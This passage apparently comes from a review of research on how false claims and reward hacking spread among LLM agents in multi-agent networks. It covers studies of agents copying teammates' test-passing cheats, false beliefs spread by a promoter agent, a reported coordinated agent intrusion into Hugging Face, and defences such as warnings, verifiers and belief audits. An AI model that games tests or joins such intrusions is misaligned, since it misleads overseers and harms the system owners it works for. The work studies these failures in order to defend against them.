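If dense networks amplify errors, cutting links is an obvious remedy, but it also leaves each agent with fewer answers to compare. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculated how this affects reliability. In their model, an agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and its neighbours' answers. If each answer is independently right 65% of the time, the vote needs at least 17 answers to reach 90% accuracy, so the agent needs at least 16 neighbours.

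Suppose that an agent with a false claim exposes each neighbour to it an average of 0.12 times before being corrected, and that a third of exposures succeed. With $k$ neighbours, it converts an average of $0.12 \times k/3$ others. This is below 1 when $k$ is less than 25, so a network with 16 to 24 links per agent is both accurate and safe. If two thirds of exposures succeed, even 16 links are too many, and no network is both accurate and safe.

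This reasoning assumes that an agent with more readers has more total influence. If each agent instead has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its readers, every extra link weakens the others, and the threshold no longer depends on the number of links.

Niu and colleagues planted a false claim in three networks of six agents running on Grok 4.3. On average, it convinced 0.67 neighbours in a ring, 1.33 when each agent had four neighbours, and 1.67 when all six were connected, which was a third of the exposed neighbours in each network. The experiment's design almost guaranteed this result. Each agent was given one reliability figure for its own source and another for its neighbour's claim, and in all 420 decisions it chose the claim with the higher figure, or answered "unsure" if the figures were equal. Two of the six sources had a lower figure than the false claim. The experiment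 therefore confirms that more agents accept a false claim when more are exposed to it, but it doesn't show how readily Grok accepts one in ordinary conversation.

### When one agent keeps promoting a claim

A plainly stated falsehood can spread widely if one agent keeps promoting it and the others can't find any evidence against it. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put six agents in a network and told one of them to argue for a false claim for ten rounds. The other five had to judge the claim, and could read their neighbours' messages, consult their own memory, and search a small simulated web. The promoter published a supporting article on that web every round, and any agent that accepted the claim published one too.

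The 540 claims were about invented things, such as nonexistent products. When the researchers simply asked the ten models about them, the models accepted between 0% and 9%. After ten rounds in a group, they accepted between 34% and 96%, depending on the model and the network. On average, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the fewest (35%) and Qwen3-32B the most (94.5%).

An agent in this experiment could find articles that supported the claim but none that refuted it, because the original web pages never mentioned the invented things. Believing in a new product on that evidence is not unreasonable. But the four Qwen models also accepted 82% of the claims that the researchers had classed as impossible, which is harder to justify.

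The network's shape hardly affected how far claims spread. With Qwen3-8B, acceptance was between 84% and 86% whether the agents were fully connected, arranged in a tree or split into two communities. Claims even settled faster in the two communities than in the fully connected group. Shape probably mattered little because every agent could find the promoter's articles on the shared web, whether or not it had a link to the promoter.

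Silencing the promoter didn't help either. In a test with two small models, Yu and colleagues silenced it after five rounds but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point.

### A teammate's accepted cheat

Agents can also pick up bad conduct from one another. The best-studied example is reward hacking, in which an agent passes an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and analysis fixed in advance. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. About 80% of these ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

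Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so a correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

Agents working in teams could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled as accepted if it had passed the tests and rejected if it had not. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated when they could see a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

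That comparison probably exaggerates the effect. It appears to come from live teams, where the record contained whatever teammates had written for the same problem. If some problems are easier to cheat on, they will produce both more cheats in the record and more cheating among its readers. Vaid avoided this difficulty by using planted records. When Vaid added a single accepted cheat to such a record, Luna's cheating rate rose from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1 went from 9% to 86%, and Terra, another GPT-5.6 model, cheated 58% of the time instead of 17%. So the effect is real and large, but the starting rate can be much higher than 4%.

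Agents also began cheating without an example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents in live teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

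### Permission or method

An accepted cheat could influence agents that read it in two ways. It may show them that the team tolerates cheating despite the rule, or it may show them how to cheat, since it contains code that passes a test no correct program can pass.

The sentence about acceptance is good evidence for permission because it contains no code. In another experiment, Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. The cheating rate fell from 96% to 68%, although the code was still there to copy.

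However, 68% is most of the agents, and most also copied cheats that the record had labelled as rejected from the start. An anonymous snippet of cheating code, with no sign that anyone had approved it, raised cheating among agents working alone from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Presenting the snippet as a teammate's accepted work made no difference. These results favour the method explanation.

Both explanations probably play a part. Some agents gave the acceptance as their reason for cheating, but a model's written reasoning can omit what caused its behaviour, so the experiments that changed the labels are more convincing. When the record showed six honest teammates whose code had failed, 14% of the agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. Neither explanation covers this result, because the record contained no cheat to copy or approve. The failures may have shown the agents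 that honest work wouldn't pass.

Vaid also tested code review, a remedy that people use. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats in the record still cheated. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. However, the experiment seems to have lacked a comparison group that saw no cheats, and about the same share of team agents (33%) cheated with an empty record, so it is unclear how much the rejected cheats contributed.

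### How far the habit carries

To see whether agents would cheat again, Vaid gave them a second problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, with the first problem still in their context, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat during that problem, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This smaller difference is what one would expect if the agents had learned the habit from the earlier conversation, which the fresh agents could not see.

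The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents cheated 44% of the time when they had a cheating neighbour and 2% of the time when they did not.

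The planted cheater can't have prompted all of the cheating. At most six of the 191 ordinary agents in each network, or about 3%, could see its code, yet 11% cheated in the first round, so some agents started on their own, perhaps because their honest neighbours kept failing. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though a planted agent was cheating there too. Whether cheating spreads evidently depends a great deal on the problem, and two problems are too few to show how often it would spread on others.

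### Differences between models

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. In all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. A lack of skill can't explain why it didn't cheat, since it had found the fault, and the result shows that cheating doesn't inevitably spread from one agent to another.

But Anthropic's models can also start cheating after seeing another model's code. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models until they cheated regularly, then showed their code to other models as reference material for new tasks. Given ten programs from one of these small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The newer Claude Opus 5 cheated in 17%. When GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could try again,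 it cheated up to 25% of the time with references from the same small model.

Hu and colleagues also followed chains in which each coder saw the previous coder's passing programs. Suppose that a small share $x$ of these programs are cheats and that each coder sees $k$ of them. The chance that a coder sees a cheat is then about $kx$. If $\theta$ is the probability that seeing one cheat leads it to cheat, and $u$ is the probability that it solves a task honestly, the share of cheats among the next passing programs is approximately

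$$x_{\text{next}} \approx \frac{k\,\theta}{u}\,x.$$

Cheating spreads if $k\theta/u$ is greater than 1. With five references ($k = 5$) and $\theta = 0.1$, a coder that solves 80% of its tasks ($u = 0.8$) has a factor of 0.63, so the cheats die out. On harder tasks, where it solves only 30%, the factor is 1.67 and the cheats spread, because there are fewer honest successes to dilute them. The experiments fit this pattern. Across all tasks, honest programs generally crowded out the cheats, but on hard tasks cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had gone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one kind of cheat became more common along the chain, as the code acquired more comments justifying it.

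### Warnings and labels

Honest agents can reduce cheating by warning their teammates. In Vaid's experiments, when the record had no labels, a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. In a separate experiment with one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the large networks, the cheating rate in the last round was 12% when honest agents sent warnings and 30% when they stayed silent.

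The same warning was much less effective when the cheat was labelled as accepted, with 82% of agents cheating, compared with 20% when it was unlabelled. The placement of an objection also mattered. When an honest agent's refusal appeared in the record above that agent's own code, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without the refusal.

Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which seems sensible because it would prevent the misleading label from appearing. Labels that only add caution are less effective. Telling GPT-4.1 that the record was only for information lowered its cheating rate from 86% to 80%, while telling it that the test was faulty lowered the rate to 44%. Telling Luna that the test was faulty had much less effect, lowering its rate from 95% to 81%.

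General advice was equally weak against the false claims in Yu and colleagues' networks. The table shows the share of honest agents that accepted a claim at the end.

| Countermeasure | When it applied | Acceptance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.4 |
| Label the original web pages as official | From the start | 83.4 |
| Remind agents to think independently | From the start | 79.7 |
| Publish articles that refute the claim | From round 6 | 57.1 |
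| Send every agent a correction | From round 6 | 27.8 |

The official labels could hardly have helped, since the pages that carried them didn't mention the claim. Corrections worked better even though they came late, and they worked best when every agent received one directly rather than having to search for it. Vaid's chat warnings and record notes differed in the same way. But Yu and colleagues' corrections may have succeeded where Vaid's late warnings mostly failed because the promoter had already fallen silent and nobody had officially accepted the false claim.

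A separate verifier can also check work before anyone else sees it. Hu and colleagues found that verifiers blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the flawed automated test.

### Tracing a claim to its source

A correction is easier to target when the source of the claim is known, but finding that source in a large group can be very hard. When agents in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 coordinated an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigators faced about 1,200 communicating agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, cites this case as the reason for a method that identifies which messages support a decision.

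The method removes messages and measures what happens. Let $M$ be all the messages that an agent has read and $h$ a score for how strongly it favours an action, such as switching off a safety log, given some set of messages. For message $i$,

$$\text{necessity} = h(M) - h(M \setminus \{i\}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = h(\{i\}) - h(\varnothing).$$

The necessity of message $i$ is how much support for the decision disappears when the agent reads everything except that message, and its sufficiency is how much support it provides by itself. If three agents repeat the same false claim, each message is sufficient but none is necessary, because the other two remain. The method therefore also tests combinations of messages to find the smallest group whose removal changes the decision.

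Repetition was common. In one test, hostile agents had falsely claimed that a colleague was travelling all week. Chidichimo took 220 cases in which an agent had believed this and asked the same agent again. With the full conversation, 58% of the answers were false. Removing the single most necessary message lowered this only to 50%, but removing the whole group of messages the method had selected lowered it to 2%. That group was about half the conversation, on average 8.2 of 16.8 messages. Deleting the same number of messages according to a simple ranking left only 4% of answers false, so the search for combinations wasn't essential here.

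Removal can also undo good decisions. In games of *Among Us*, where players vote to expel hidden impostors, the method reduced repeat votes against a correctly identified impostor from 92% to 54%. The method identifies what a decision depends on, but someone has to judge separately whether the decision is wrong.

### Blocking and rollback

Xie and colleagues built a system that checks claims as they travel. It sits between the agents and handles each message in four steps:

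1. It splits the message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from them pass, and claims that contradict them don't.
3. It checks uncertain claims against a knowledge base or forwards them with a tag, depending on how strict its settings are.
4. If any claim fails, it holds back the message and returns it to its author with the contrary evidence and a request to rewrite it.

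With the checker on its lightest setting, the final product was free of the planted falsehood in 89% of runs, averaged over three frameworks and several kinds of falsehood. The strictest setting raised this to 94%, while having agents review their own messages achieved 32%. The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens for each usable result, compared with 21,000 for the lightest and 13,000 for self-review. Some cases had weaker results, including one in which only 58% of runs on the lightest setting ended free of the falsehood. The checker could also consult a knowledge base that the researchers had built, which a real group may not have.

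Detecting false claims without blocking them barely helped. Only 3.1% of runs ended free of the falsehood, compared with 2.2% with no protection. In the model's terms, the system lowers the transmission rate. In one fully connected group, the least resource-intensive setting reduced the fitted rate from 0.26 to 0.05, and the share of agents holding the falsehood at the end fell from 76% to 17%. However, the fitted correction rate was zero, so the group was still above the threshold and, according to the model, the falsehood would have kept spreading in a longer run.

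Returning one message to its author is the simplest kind of rollback. If other agents have already used the claim, someone also has to find and undo what they built on it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record agents' work, points out that this requires a record of which later claims and actions depended on the invalid one. Xie and colleagues argue that late corrections take more work for this reason. Their measurement doesn't prove it, because they counted the polluted rounds before each correction, and waiting longer adds to that count anyway.

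### A proposal for auditable belief updates

In October 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* that agents keep such records for everything they treat as true. They define a "belief" as a stored commitment that guides what an agent does, without implying that the agent has a mind like a person's. Each record would include how strongly the agent holds the belief, how uncertain it is, the evidence, the reliability of the source, and how vulnerable the belief is to manipulation.

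Suppose an agent in the shop example changes the return deadline from 14 days to 40. The record would show what prompted the change. A check that Li and colleagues call a cognitive firewall would block a large change that had little evidence behind it and seemed to exploit a vulnerability. If three other agents had all reported 40 days, a second check would test whether they had learned this independently or from the same message. Their agreement would count for less if the sources were connected, the evidence was thin, there were signs of coordination, or all the support came from one part of the network. The second check addresses the repeated claims that Chidichimo found so hard to dislodge and the tendency of single models to follow a unanimous group.

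So far this is mostly a design. On 1,013 deceptive prompts, a prototype reduced the rate of unsafe responses from 68% to 8%, and it wrongly blocked 1% of harmless prompts. In 400 attacks through tools and stored memories, it cut the success rate from 6.5% to zero. These tests were of single agents. Li and colleagues also simulated a manipulative adviser and a deceptive player in a party game, using starting beliefs and signals they chose themselves. Neither simulation tests the check for independent agreement.

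That check may be the hardest part to build, because five copies of one model can make the same mistake without exchanging a message, and a record of who told whom would make their agreement look independent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that translating conversation into belief records can introduce errors, and that the checks may block legitimate changes of mind. If the system kept such records about its human users, a list of which beliefs are easiest to shift would be as useful to a manipulator as to an auditor.
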